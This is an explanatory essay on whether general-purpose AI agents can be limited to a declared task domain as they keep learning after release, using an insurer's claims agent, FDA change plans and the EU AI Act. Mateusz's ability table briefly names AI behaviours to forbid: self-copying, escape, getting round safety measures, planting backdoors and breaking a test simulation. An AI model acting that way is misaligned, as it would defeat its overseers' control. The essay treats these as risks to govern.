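# Declared task domains as a limit on what general-purpose AI systems may learn after deployment

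## What a declared domain is and who has proposed one

A declared domain is a set of tasks, named in advance, within which an AI system may keep improving after its release. The idea comes from proposals that would restrict AI without banning it. The leading AI products run on general-purpose models, which can each draft a contract, debug a program and explain a blood test. Many people who worry about how such models will develop would still like insurers, hospitals and garages to have software that gets better with practice. Under a declared domain, the software could keep getting better at its job while its other abilities stayed roughly as they were at release.

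Suppose an insurer uses an agent to handle car accident claims. The agent is a general language model with software that lets the model open files, send letters and propose payments. The insurer has declared the agent's domain as "settling motor insurance claims". When a claim comes in, the agent reads the driver's account, checks the policy, looks at photographs of the damage, compares the garage's estimate with past repairs and proposes a sum. Some weeks later the insurer finds out whether the driver accepted or complained, or whether the garage found more damage under the bonnet. The agent can learn from these outcomes. An adaptation is any lasting change to a deployed system that alters what it can do, and it can happen in three ways.

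The insurer can change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. To do this, the insurer collects a few thousand closed claims, marks which settlements held up, and trains the model further on them. The model uses the same weights for every task, so this training can also affect anything else it does.

Alternatively, the agent can keep a memory while its weights stay frozen. After each claim, it writes a note, such as "this garage quotes for two bumpers when one is damaged", and looks it up when a similar claim arrives. A person can read and delete these notes. Some notes will also apply outside car claims, though. For example, a note that a dated photograph outweighs a recollection is also good advice in a tax office.

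The last route is the scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and program code that turns a model into an agent. The insurer's engineers, or the agent itself, may rewrite the standing instructions or add a small program that pulls prices out of repair invoices. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that placing a model in a scaffold can widen its abilities and monitoring it can shrink them. The abilities of the assembled system are what matter for the outside world, and a rule that covered only training would not limit changes to memory or the scaffold.

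### Use, training and gains

Someone who wants to hold this agent to motor claims could mean several things by it.

One is a limit on use, under which the agent may handle only motor claims. If a manager asks for help with a burglary claim, the agent refuses. Engineers call this scoping: making a model answer requests inside a domain and refuse all others. Work that gets past the limit is called out-of-domain use. A limit on use does not limit ability, so the agent could become steadily better at burglary claims without ever handling one.

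Another is a limit on training, under which the agent may learn only from motor claims. The insurer can document this with a list of files. But motor claims contain contract language, arithmetic, medical reports on whiplash and accounts that are not entirely truthful, so practice on them may well also make the agent better at reading leases.

The rule also limits gains. The agent may get better at motor claims, but it may not improve at other tasks, or may improve only up to some allowance. Any change in ability on tasks outside the domain, up or down, is spillover. A spillover gain larger than the rule permits is an excursion.

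Strictly understood, a declared domain is a limit on gains. Proposals often limit use or training instead, because an inspector can check those limits from logs and data files. To check a limit on gains, someone has to test the agent on work outside its domain, both before and after it learns, and the range of such work is unlimited. Few texts propose a limit on gains outright. Parts of the idea appear across a decade of writing, most of it about much more powerful systems than a claims agent.

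### From empty learners to bounded services

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, set out an early and unusually concrete scheme for limiting a powerful system to one subject. He designed it for a situation in which AI can already improve itself, nobody can understand how it works, and companies will use it anyway because the profits are large. He proposed separating the ability to learn from the things learned.

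The developers first have the AI write a smaller version of itself. They accept the shortest version, measured by minimum description length (MDL), that can still pass a broad set of tests after studying for them. Vocabulary, history and most of biology take up a lot of room and are easy to teach again later, so the compression removes them and leaves a very good learner with almost no knowledge. The developers then teach each copy one subject from a curriculum they have audited, a step Drexler calls knowledge metering. They can compress the resulting specialist a second time, until it no longer learns.

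He also dealt with learning on the job, and came closer to the insurer's problem than most later writers. His strict option is to start every task from the same saved checkpoint, so nothing carries over to the next. The looser option is to keep a catalogue. In his example of an engineering system, a component he calls the curator stores designs that are new enough and good enough, and the components that generate designs can look them up later. The system accumulates experience only in the form of designs. An insurer could copy this by wiping the agent after each claim but letting it keep a table of vehicles, damage and repair costs in a fixed format.

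How tightly such measures confine a system depends on what it can infer from what it has. Drexler writes that the bounds on inference are sometimes clear, but that with samples of informal knowledge about the world, their extent may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". Motor claims are that kind of sample, since they contain thousands of short accounts of how people drive, work, fall ill and lie. He also warns that safe specialist systems can form an unsafe system when combined. He doesn't say who should decide where one subject ends and the next begins, or how, and he lists the partition of knowledge into domains among the topics that need more study.

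A bigger obstacle today is that the scheme assumes a system that has not yet learned anything. The insurer's model has been trained on an enormous amount of text before it handles any claims, and limiting what it learns afterwards cannot remove what it learned before. The checkpoint and the catalogue can still be used, since they govern only what the system learns from then on.

Four years later, Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers can bound the tasks a system focuses on without bounding what it knows about the world. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services. In Mateusz's summary, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation is one of Drexler's examples: wide knowledge of the world can make a translation system better, but its task is still translation. On this view, the scope of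 a system's competence can be bounded even if it is fuzzy.

Drexler allows for learning after deployment, but through developers rather than an agent that modifies itself. The developers pool experience from many deployed copies and use it in research and upgrades. Choosing the tasks is also part of development, so whoever builds the service does it. The insurer would send closed claims back to the developer and periodically receive a new version. An auditor would at least have a fixed product to test between versions. But a service that improves by taking in more knowledge of the world also gains general knowledge, and a limit on gains would have to count that.

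### Lists of required and forbidden abilities

Mateusz's post again proposes limiting ability itself. It describes a space with one dimension for every ability an AI system might have. A system below a certain floor in this space is of little use, and one above a certain ceiling has a dangerous combination of abilities. Bounded AI stays between the two, strong in a few directions and weak in others. For each application, the developer would list what the system must be able to do and what it must be unable to do. Mateusz sketches both lists for four cases.

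| Application | Required abilities | Forbidden abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assistant that searches for drugs | Understanding the literature; using research tools; turning findings into chemical searches; designing tests on cells and organoids and correcting faults | Good modelling of human psychology and social dynamics, persuasion included; enough computer engineering to copy itself or escape |
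| Assistant built into a computer's operating system | General skill with computers | The kind of skill that would let it get round safety measures, do large damage or escape |
| Software engineering agent | Software engineering | Escape; self-improvement; deliberately planting backdoors and vulnerabilities |
| AI surgeon guiding a robot | Producing plans, by a method people can understand, that respect constraints such as sparing the patient's organs | Understanding the test simulation well enough to break it; probably any knowledge irrelevant to medicine, apart from language |

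In the software engineer's row, the required ability and the forbidden one are largely the same, because a programmer who can find and close a security hole can also leave one open. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when the beneficial abilities are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage, and says that such domains are common. Motor claims would have a milder form of this problem. The agent has to negotiate with drivers and other insurers, and it needs a good sense of how people deceive to catch fraud, so its list of required abilities would include some that the laboratory assistant's list forbids.

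Mateusz says little about learning after deployment. One of the software agent's safety measures is that it may not improve itself. In a footnote, Mateusz asks how likely a system is to drift over the ceiling through self-modification or ordinary learning, but does not answer. Mateusz also does not say who would write the lists. Governments could require a specification for high-risk applications, covering the limits on ability, the domain, its boundary and the means of keeping the system from crossing it. Mateusz names no body to approve such a specification and no procedure for drawing one up.

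Researchers have begun to test on real models whether a system can be built to such a specification. Mateusz was optimistic partly because the models of early 2025 had odd gaps in their abilities. OpenAI's o1, for instance, answered doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally. Mateusz acknowledges in the post that such gaps might not last.

### Who would draw the boundary

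A flowchart in Avin's *AI Regulation* is the closest thing to a procedure for declaring a domain. It maps the steps a developer of a large civilian model would go through, from permission to train to eventual public release. At the specialisation stage, the developer identifies domains where the model could be useful, designs a training regime to specialise it in them, submits the regime to an external audit and logs it with the national regulator before starting that training. If specialisation leads to perverse or unexpected behaviour, the developer stops, reports to the regulator and publishes an alert.

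The developer chooses the domain, and an auditor and a regulator can see the choice. However, the developer logs a plan for training, and nobody promises that the model will improve at nothing else. The trigger for stopping is strange behaviour, which an unnoticed gain in a related skill may not cause. After release, Avin has the developer watch for misuse and unexpected behaviour, but the flowchart has no step for a model that keeps learning in use.

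ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a campaign group, has no declared domains and would limit capability gains instead. A company that builds on a licensed model would need an application licence, and approval would be automatic if the application brought no significant upgrade in capability. This limit is crude, but it has an advantage over Avin's log because the regulator would look at what the modified system can do. ControlAI does not define "significant" and would leave the thresholds to a safety board. It also does not specify whether an agent that learns every week must apply every week.

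The same brief proposes that the regulator prohibit autonomous self-improvement and AI systems that improve other AI systems. Read strictly, the ban on self-improvement would cover a claims agent that rewrites its own instructions, even if its work is routine. A declared domain is in effect a request for an exemption from such bans.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger is greatest when a system combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He proposes strict liability for anyone who creates or operates such a system, meaning they would answer for harm whether or not they were at fault. A developer could avoid this liability by making a safety case, an argued demonstration that the system is weak, narrow, passive or otherwise under control. Later, a licensing agency would base its decisions on such cases and on independent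 audits. Developers could therefore claim that a system is narrow and others would check the claim, but none of the four key provisions in his chapter on prevention has the developer name a set of tasks and bind itself to them. Aguirre says little about learning, though in a note he suggests forbidding systems that can autonomously self-improve, along with those that replicate or that developers design to escape.

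The most drastic of the proposals leaves considerable room for narrow systems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and let those below 10²² go ahead without approval. Coalition authorities would approve and supervise runs in between, and inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods. The treaty would also restrict research but explicitly exempt safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars. The main text gives examples of application-specific AI but no procedure for declaring an application.

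Thresholds of this kind would barely restrict the insurer. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token, or fragment of a word, in the data. Retraining a model of 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens of claims would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundredth of the lower threshold. Notes in a memory and changes to a scaffold need no training. Scher and colleagues are aware of the general weakness. They write that their framework concentrates on training because controls on running a model would be more invasive, and they see a major risk to the agreement in any future method that makes much better use of fine-tuning or of computation at run time. The working procedures for products that keep changing are in the rules for medical devices and in EU law.

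### General ability in narrow work

All these writers want to keep the useful part of AI progress and stop progress toward general systems. Aguirre makes the fullest hopeful case. He argues that medicine does not need an artificial medical researcher because human researchers would do very well with better tools. Some of the best tools are already narrow. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 general-purpose model. Mateusz also cites AlphaFold as proof that a bounded system can bring large benefits.

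AlphaFold is a good argument for narrow systems but a weak one for declared domains, because it was narrow from the start and doesn't need to be kept from learning other subjects, such as law. Motor claims arrive in ordinary language, with doctors' letters and disputed accounts of the accident, so the best system for them is likely to be a general one with some extra training. Aguirre concedes as much about self-driving cars. Driving is nominally a narrow task, and fairly small systems do it fairly reliably, but doing it reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the real world. He expects that developers with a fixed budget of computation might spend half of it on a general model and the rest on making that model excellent at a few things, which roughly describes the insurer's agent.

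A declared domain restricts only what a system learns after release, so the system can already be general when it is released. The more serious doubt is whether later learning can stay within the domain. Aguirre remarks in a note that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two. He gives no measurements, but if this holds for learning on the job, learning within the domain would tend to make the system more capable outside it. An insurer's agent that got much better at difficult claims would do so partly by reading more carefully, planning further ahead and checking its own work, and those habits are useful in almost any job. The insurer would then have to choose between breaking its declaration and giving up the most valuable part of the learning.

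Drexler's catalogue supports the opposite conclusion, because some learning is local, such as the going rate for a bumper, which helps with bumpers. Only experiments can settle how much of an agent's improvement comes from local knowledge like bumper prices and how much from general skills like careful reading. The answer may differ for weights, memory and scaffold.

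## How existing rules handle products that keep changing

Medical regulators faced a problem similar to the insurer's years ago, when hospitals began to buy software that could improve with each batch of patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterward, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer must normally apply again before making a significant change. A program that changed significantly every month would therefore normally need a new application every month, which gave manufacturers good reason to stop their software from learning after release.

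### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The FDA lets manufacturers make planned changes to a device after it is authorised, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes when it applies to sell the device, and once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan together, it can make them without seeking authorisation again. The agency proposed the idea in 2019 and authorised the first plans as early as 2020, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote the plans into statute at the end of 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts, and the current edition, issued in August 2025, keeps them.

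In the description of modifications, the FDA asks the manufacturer to list a small number of specific changes that it can test. Retraining on data from new patients to raise accuracy would qualify, and adding support for another make of scanner might too. The manufacturer also states how often it will update the device, whether all copies change in the same way or each hospital's copy adapts to its own patients, and whether a person or a program carries out the update. The FDA is willing to consider fully automatic updates, but suggests that manufacturers limit how far these can go.

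The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, and it sets the pass marks in advance. The manufacturer keeps the test data separate from the training data and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one, so that small declines cannot add up unnoticed. If a new version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and drops the change.

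In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, including effects on the device's other functions. This is the part of the plan that comes closest to addressing spillover. The protocol must also include checks that the device still meets any specifications a change might unintentionally affect. But these checks cover only what the manufacturer has already specified, so they do not test for an ability that nobody has written down.

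The statute requires every planned change to keep the device within its intended use. The indications for use, which name the condition the device addresses and the patients it is for, should generally stay the same too. The FDA finds it hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe and effective under most new indications.

A change fits the plan only if the plan lists it and the manufacturer has followed the protocol. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists this change, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the set of correct answers used to test the software) from the one in its protocol, so it must apply again. The guidance is not binding, but under the law behind it, a device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it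 or seek an injunction.

### An unplanned ability in a patient monitor

The FDA's first worked example closely resembles the problem of a declared domain. A program in an intensive care unit reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms. Its authorised plan allows it to retrain the model on more data as long as the model's sensitivity, the share of real crises it catches, stays within a fixed margin of the original's.

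Suppose this works, so that false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer then updates the label, tells the hospitals and files its records, but doesn't need to submit a new application.

In the FDA's next version of the example, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that the false alarm rate and sensitivity are unchanged, but that the model can now predict instability before it starts. To add this to the device's indications for use, the manufacturer has to apply again, because the plan did not cover prediction or include methods for testing it.

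Under a declared domain, this could be an excursion. Permitted training on permitted data produced an ability that nobody had planned. The manufacturer noticed the ability, and nothing in the example suggests that the plan required a search for new ones. The FDA is involved because the manufacturer wants to claim the ability. The agency does not say whether a manufacturer that did not want to claim it could release the retrained model without mentioning prediction, which is the case that matters most to anyone who wants to limit gains.

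In another example, a program checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its manufacturer uses the same image database to train it to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The FDA requires a new authorisation even though the new function is as accurate as the old one. A rule based only on training data would have allowed the change without one, since the images were the same.

### How many devices have a plan

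Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. A list of modifications was reported for 90% of those plans, a protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. These figures measure disclosure and do not sort the planned changes by kind, so they do not show how many companies plan routine retraining and how many plan more ambitious changes.

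A company has used one such plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the developers checked that the new version did no worse than the old one in particular groups of patients. These tests all concern lung disease, and they set minimums. The developers had no reason to set a maximum, because it isn't a problem if a diagnostic program performs better than promised.

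### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to many more kinds of product. It sets strict rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or work as medical devices. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, declares an intended purpose, which covers what the system is for and the context and conditions in which people should use it. The system then goes through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements for that purpose.

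A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

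The EU AI Act's approach resembles the American plan but leaves out most of the detail. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe the permitted changes. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, the provider also carries out the assessment itself. Such a provider could therefore describe the permitted changes broadly without needing outside approval before the system went on sale.

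Providers are tempted to cover as much as they can in the first assessment, because fewer changes will then need another one. Schnurr (2026) observes this in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. He imagines a retailer with a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department starts to use it for promotions too, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Unless the first assessment covered all these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification.

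His milder variants are harder to judge. The retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications, which could change its accuracy for some groups of applicants. It might only lower the cut-off for the shortlist, without changing any code or training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. The intended purpose would then stay the same, but everything the system could do besides ranking applicants may have changed.

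General-purpose systems fit the scheme worst. Schnurr points out that they usually have no initial assessment to compare a change with. A company that turns a chatbot into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. But an agent with access to a company's files might begin sorting job applicants without anyone having deployed it for that. The Act was written for people who decide what a product is for, and Schnurr thinks it deals poorly with a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour.

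As of December 2026, providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to follow these rules. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that it moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Until then, Article 43(4) will rarely apply, because it presupposes a first assessment that providers do not yet have to make. The EU AI Act's *Article 96* also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, Schnurr described these as still forthcoming.

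The EU's separate law on medical devices may also change. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost of a new assessment now often leads manufacturers to sell a model that does not learn. The reform would introduce change control plans like the American ones. These plans would cover only the changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, but manufacturers of the more innovative systems often cannot foresee how those systems will change.

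### Which models count as general

Another part of the AI Act deals with general-purpose models directly, and providers of these models have had to meet its obligations since 2 August 2025. Shortly before that date, the Commission published guidelines on these obligations. The guidelines are not binding, but the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge expects them to show how national regulators will read the Act (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

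The Commission's guidelines are a rare official attempt to distinguish general models from narrow ones. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication, because the Act's definition depends on whether a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission counts a model that only transcribes speech as too narrow, even though it produces text and may pass the computation threshold. Its other examples of narrow models include ones that play chess, model the weather or sharpen images.

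These models, like AlphaFold, were narrow from the start, so the examples don't help with the insurer's model, which would remain general-purpose even after further training on car claims.

The Commission also had to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. Its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is close to a limit on gains. For practical use, though, the Commission instead treats the company as the provider if its further training used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

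The insurer could retrain the model on claims every week for more than six hundred years before the total computation reached a third of that used in the original training. A model with 100 billion weights that learned from ten trillion tokens of text took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and a third of that is 2 × 10²⁴. Each weekly retraining would take 6 × 10¹⁹.

Most adaptation after release uses a small, well-chosen set of examples, and the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much this can change a model. It may be a fair guide when a large company continues a model's basic training.

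The US Congress is considering three main proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law yet. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), they would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. These controls apply to a whole model and do not depend on a declared domain.

### Operating conditions for self-driving cars

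The closest term to "declared domain" is "operational design domain", from automated driving. It means the conditions in which a company has designed its driving system to work. The standard definition comes from SAE International, an engineering body, and covers factors such as road type, area, weather, time of day and traffic. A company might declare that its cars drive themselves on certain city streets, below a certain speed and not in heavy snow.

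A car can check most of these conditions as it drives. It tracks its position and speed, and its sensors can detect rain. When the car is about to leave the domain, a less automated system alerts the driver to take over, while a more automated one brings the car to a safe stop. In California, a company that applies to put driverless cars on public roads has to state the cars' domain and certify that they cannot drive themselves outside it.

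The declared domain is a good limit on use because anyone can observe the outside conditions that define it. But a company may retrain its software on millions of miles of driving in snow while the domain still excludes snow. The cars will then have to stop when it snows even though they are able to keep driving.

The same approach would work for part of the insurer's problem. The insurer could use a program to block the agent from opening any file without a motor policy number. That would keep the agent's work inside the domain about as well as a map-based limit keeps a car inside a city.

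| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the boundary | The manufacturer proposes it and the FDA authorises it | The provider, in most cases without outside approval | The manufacturer, which in California names it in a permit application |
| What the declaration covers | Intended use and a list of changes | Intended purpose and any changes the provider foresaw | Roads, areas, weather, speeds and similar conditions |
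| What someone measures | Performance on the device's task, against minimums in the plan | Compliance with the Act's requirements for that purpose | Safe driving within the conditions, and whether the conditions hold |
| What follows a breach | A new application; the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction | A new assessment; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The car hands over or stops; the regulator can suspend the permit |

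### A change plan for the claims agent

The American device plan is the most thorough of these arrangements, so it is the best one to test on the insurer's agent. European law would require little of the agent anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not settling motor claims.

The insurer's plan might read as follows. The intended use is to propose settlements for motor claims. Every three months the insurer will retrain the model on closed claims, to raise the share of proposals that fall within 5% of the final cost from 80% to 85%. It will hold back 2,000 closed claims for testing and compare each new version with the original and the previous one. Errors at the driver's expense must not become more common. If a version fails, the insurer keeps the old one. The impact assessment considers what would happen if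 the agent learned to copy the habits of one office that makes low offers.

This is a decent plan that would protect drivers. Suppose that a round of retraining brings the share up to 86%. The agent has learned to compare conflicting accounts more carefully and to look for the policy clause that decides the case, so it has also become considerably better at contract disputes in general. The new version passes every test in the plan, since the insurer tests only motor claims. Even a test on contracts would not have flagged this improvement if, like the plan's usual tests, it looked only for results that are too low.

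The FDA has good reasons to leave this out. A program that reads X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes can only flag an image or leave it alone. Its weights may contain a lot of information about collapsed lungs, but nobody can use it until the manufacturer builds a new output, and at that point the FDA hears about it. The insurer's agent, however, answers in ordinary language, so anyone who asks can use a new ability as soon as the agent gains it. The patient monitor falls between the two, since its existing alarm could start to sound early without any new output.

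The plan also depends on the manufacturer's intentions, because a device's intended use is largely what its maker says it is for. A company that sells a claims agent will say that it is for claims. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a summary from Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), acknowledges that AI systems may show capabilities beyond their validated scope. The summary, which is not agency policy, covers a February 2026 workshop on two medical products that use language models, one of which listens to consultations and writes up the doctor's notes.

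The participants thought that whether a product is regulated should depend on what it does, and that a maker's stated intent and a disclaimer were not enough to exempt it. They suggested guardrails that restrict answers to certain uses, and proposed that makers monitor performance figures and customer reviews for signs that a product had strayed beyond those uses. They also thought that doctors might notice signs that patients would miss. These measures can reveal out-of-domain use, but not an ability that nobody has yet tried to use.

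Frequent change is also a problem, because the FDA wants a limited number of specific modifications, with a test for each. An agent that writes itself a note after every claim may change thousands of times a week, and no one can say in advance what the notes will contain. The FDA suggests boundaries for automatic updates, which seems to favor a fixed format like that of Drexler's catalogue, but free-form advice on how to judge a witness would be hard to fit into such a format.

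A bigger change may come from outside the insurer. If the company that supplies the underlying model replaces it, the agent's abilities all shift at once, and the insurer may not know which ones changed. In an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asks how medical device makers could detect and respond to updates of models they buy from others, as Covington reports. The paper is a request for comments, not a policy. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) adds that current quality rules call for new verification when the maker changes a design, whereas generative AI may change continuously or drift without any distinct modification. She thinks change control plans could help.

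The FDA is considering evaluating the finished device as the maker has configured it, rather than the underlying model alone, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. That is sensible for patients, who only encounter the finished device. But it would miss much of what matters for a limit on capability gains, because a configuration can hide an ability that the model still has, and the next change to the scaffold can bring it out again.

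A regulator could try to fix the insurer's plan by adding a second set of tests with maximum scores instead of minimums. The agent would have to score at least 85% on motor claims, but no more than a few points above its original score on leases, tax returns and computer programs. The FDA's method would suit this fairly well, since it already compares each version with the original. But someone would first have to choose the tasks for the second set and find out how much scores on them tend to rise anyway when a model gets better at its job.

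## Defining a domain, and how far abilities rise together

The insurer has to decide which work counts as motor claims before it can choose tasks for a second set of tests. It could define the boundary in at least five ways, each of which would misclassify some work.

### Where motor claims stop

The shortest way to define a domain is with a subject label, such as "settling motor insurance claims". Everyone at the company knows roughly what that means, but it covers a lot. Whiplash claims alone involve hospital reports and arguments about liability. The label also leaves out work the job requires. When a thief breaks a car window and takes a laptop, the driver's household policy may cover the laptop, and the agent has to read that policy to work out who pays for what.

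A list of tasks is more precise. The insurer could name the steps, from checking the policy to proposing a sum, or it could define the domain as whatever improves results on its 2,000 held-back claims. But a step such as comparing two accounts of one event is also much of what a magistrate does, and a list of tests doesn't limit how the agent gets better at them. Lists also go out of date. One written before the insurer covered electric cars would exclude claims for damaged batteries.

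Machine-learning researchers usually define a domain by its data. Here, the domain is the stream of claims that reaches the motor department, with each kind of claim as common as it is there. It includes anything that turns up in the files, even an occasional misdirected letter about a burst pipe. But a change in the mix of claims takes the agent outside its domain, even though its job stays the same. For example, the department may receive ten thousand claims for dented car roofs in the week after a hailstorm, which is strictly a new distribution.

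The insurer could instead limit the agent's output, for example to a sum of money, a reason code and one of twenty standard letters. The program that checks X-rays for feeding tubes stays narrow largely because its output is limited in this way. A fixed format blocks most abilities that need free text, but an agent given a burglary file could still value the stolen jewellery. The format would also stop the agent from explaining a low offer to an angry driver in its own words, which is a large part of the job.

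Lists of required and forbidden abilities, like Mateusz's, come closest to limiting gains. They still allow any ability that nobody thought to forbid, such as skill at guessing which drivers will give up rather than appeal. And an insurer that forbids programming would also stop an agent from writing a formula to add up invoices.

Abilities are also hard to measure apart from the tasks that use them, so in practice a list of abilities tends to become a list of tests. *SkillEval* (2026) estimated how well language models had mastered dozens of separate skills and checked the estimates against the models' accuracy on new questions. Controlling for each model's overall accuracy, the estimates correlated with accuracy on the new questions at 0.35 on average, compared with 0.22 when the assignments of questions to skills were shuffled. Controlling for scores on 38 ordinary subtasks, the correlation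 was only 0.02.

A limit on gains depends on test scores, because a gain is the difference between an earlier score and a later one. The other descriptions of a domain give only labels, which can't be subtracted, so they can only guide the choice of tests.

### Counting gains inside and outside

Suppose the insurer and a regulator agree on a panel of n tests, one for each domain they care about, with motor claims as number 1. The agent takes all of them before and after it learns. If its score on test j changes by Δⱼ, the adaptation becomes a list of numbers, or vector:

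Δ = (Δ₁, Δ₂, …, Δₙ)

The rule leaves Δ₁ free and puts a ceiling cⱼ on every other entry, so that Δⱼ ≤ cⱼ whenever j is not 1. The spillover ratio for domain j is the change outside divided by the change inside:

rⱼ = Δⱼ / Δ₁

Suppose the share of sound motor settlements rises from 80% to 86%, while the agent's score rises from 60% to 63% on contract disputes and falls from 55% to 54% on tax returns. The vector of changes is (6, 3, −1), and the spillover ratios are 0.5 for contracts and about −0.17 for tax. If the ceiling is two points for every task outside the domain, the gain on contracts is an excursion. The loss on tax returns does not break the rule, though the insurer may want to know about it.

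If a ratio stays steady, the insurer can also divide the ceiling by it to work out how much learning the rule will allow. A ceiling of two points and a ratio of 0.5 allow four points of progress on motor claims. The domain that allows the least progress sets the limit for the whole agent. As with the FDA's comparisons, the ceiling has to apply to total gains since the original release, or small weekly gains would add up unnoticed.

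These scores can be misleading. Going from 90% to 96% removes more than half of the remaining errors, while going from 50% to 56% removes about an eighth, so the same six-point gain may reflect very different amounts of learning. Researchers sometimes convert percentages to log-odds, which stretches the scale near the top. The ratio means little when the agent has barely improved at its own job, because the divisor is then close to zero. A coarse panel can also hide an excursion. If the agent gains eight points on leases and nothing on three other kinds of contract, its average for contracts rises by only two.

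### When a gain outside is unavoidable

For some pairs of domains, no method of training could maintain the ceiling. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) contains a theorem that shows when this happens. The researchers had the opposite aim of making skill carry over, for instance when a spam filter trained on one group's email is used on a new user's inbox. They define a domain as a distribution of cases together with a function that gives the right answer to each.

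Take decisions with two possible answers, such as pay or refuse. Let the source domain S be motor claims and the target domain T be household claims. For every rule h that the system could learn:

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here εₛ(h) is the share of motor claims that the rule gets wrong, and εₜ(h) is the share of household claims it gets wrong. Any two rules that the system could learn will disagree on some share of motor claims and some share of household claims. The distance d is twice the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs of rules, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single rule the system could learn can achieve. Estimating d from a limited number of files requires a further term, which shrinks as the number of files grows.

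The proof compares h with that best joint rule. On household claims, h can make more errors than the joint rule only where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher on household claims than on motor claims. On motor claims, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

Suppose that at release the agent gets 20% of motor decisions and 30% of household decisions wrong, that half the distance is 10 points, and that λ is 4 points. Training then reduces the motor error to 5%. The household error is then at most 5 + 10 + 4 = 19%, so the agent has improved by at least 11 points on household claims, even if the insurer kept every household claim out of the training data. A two-point limit on improvement in household claims would have required the insurer to stop training much earlier.

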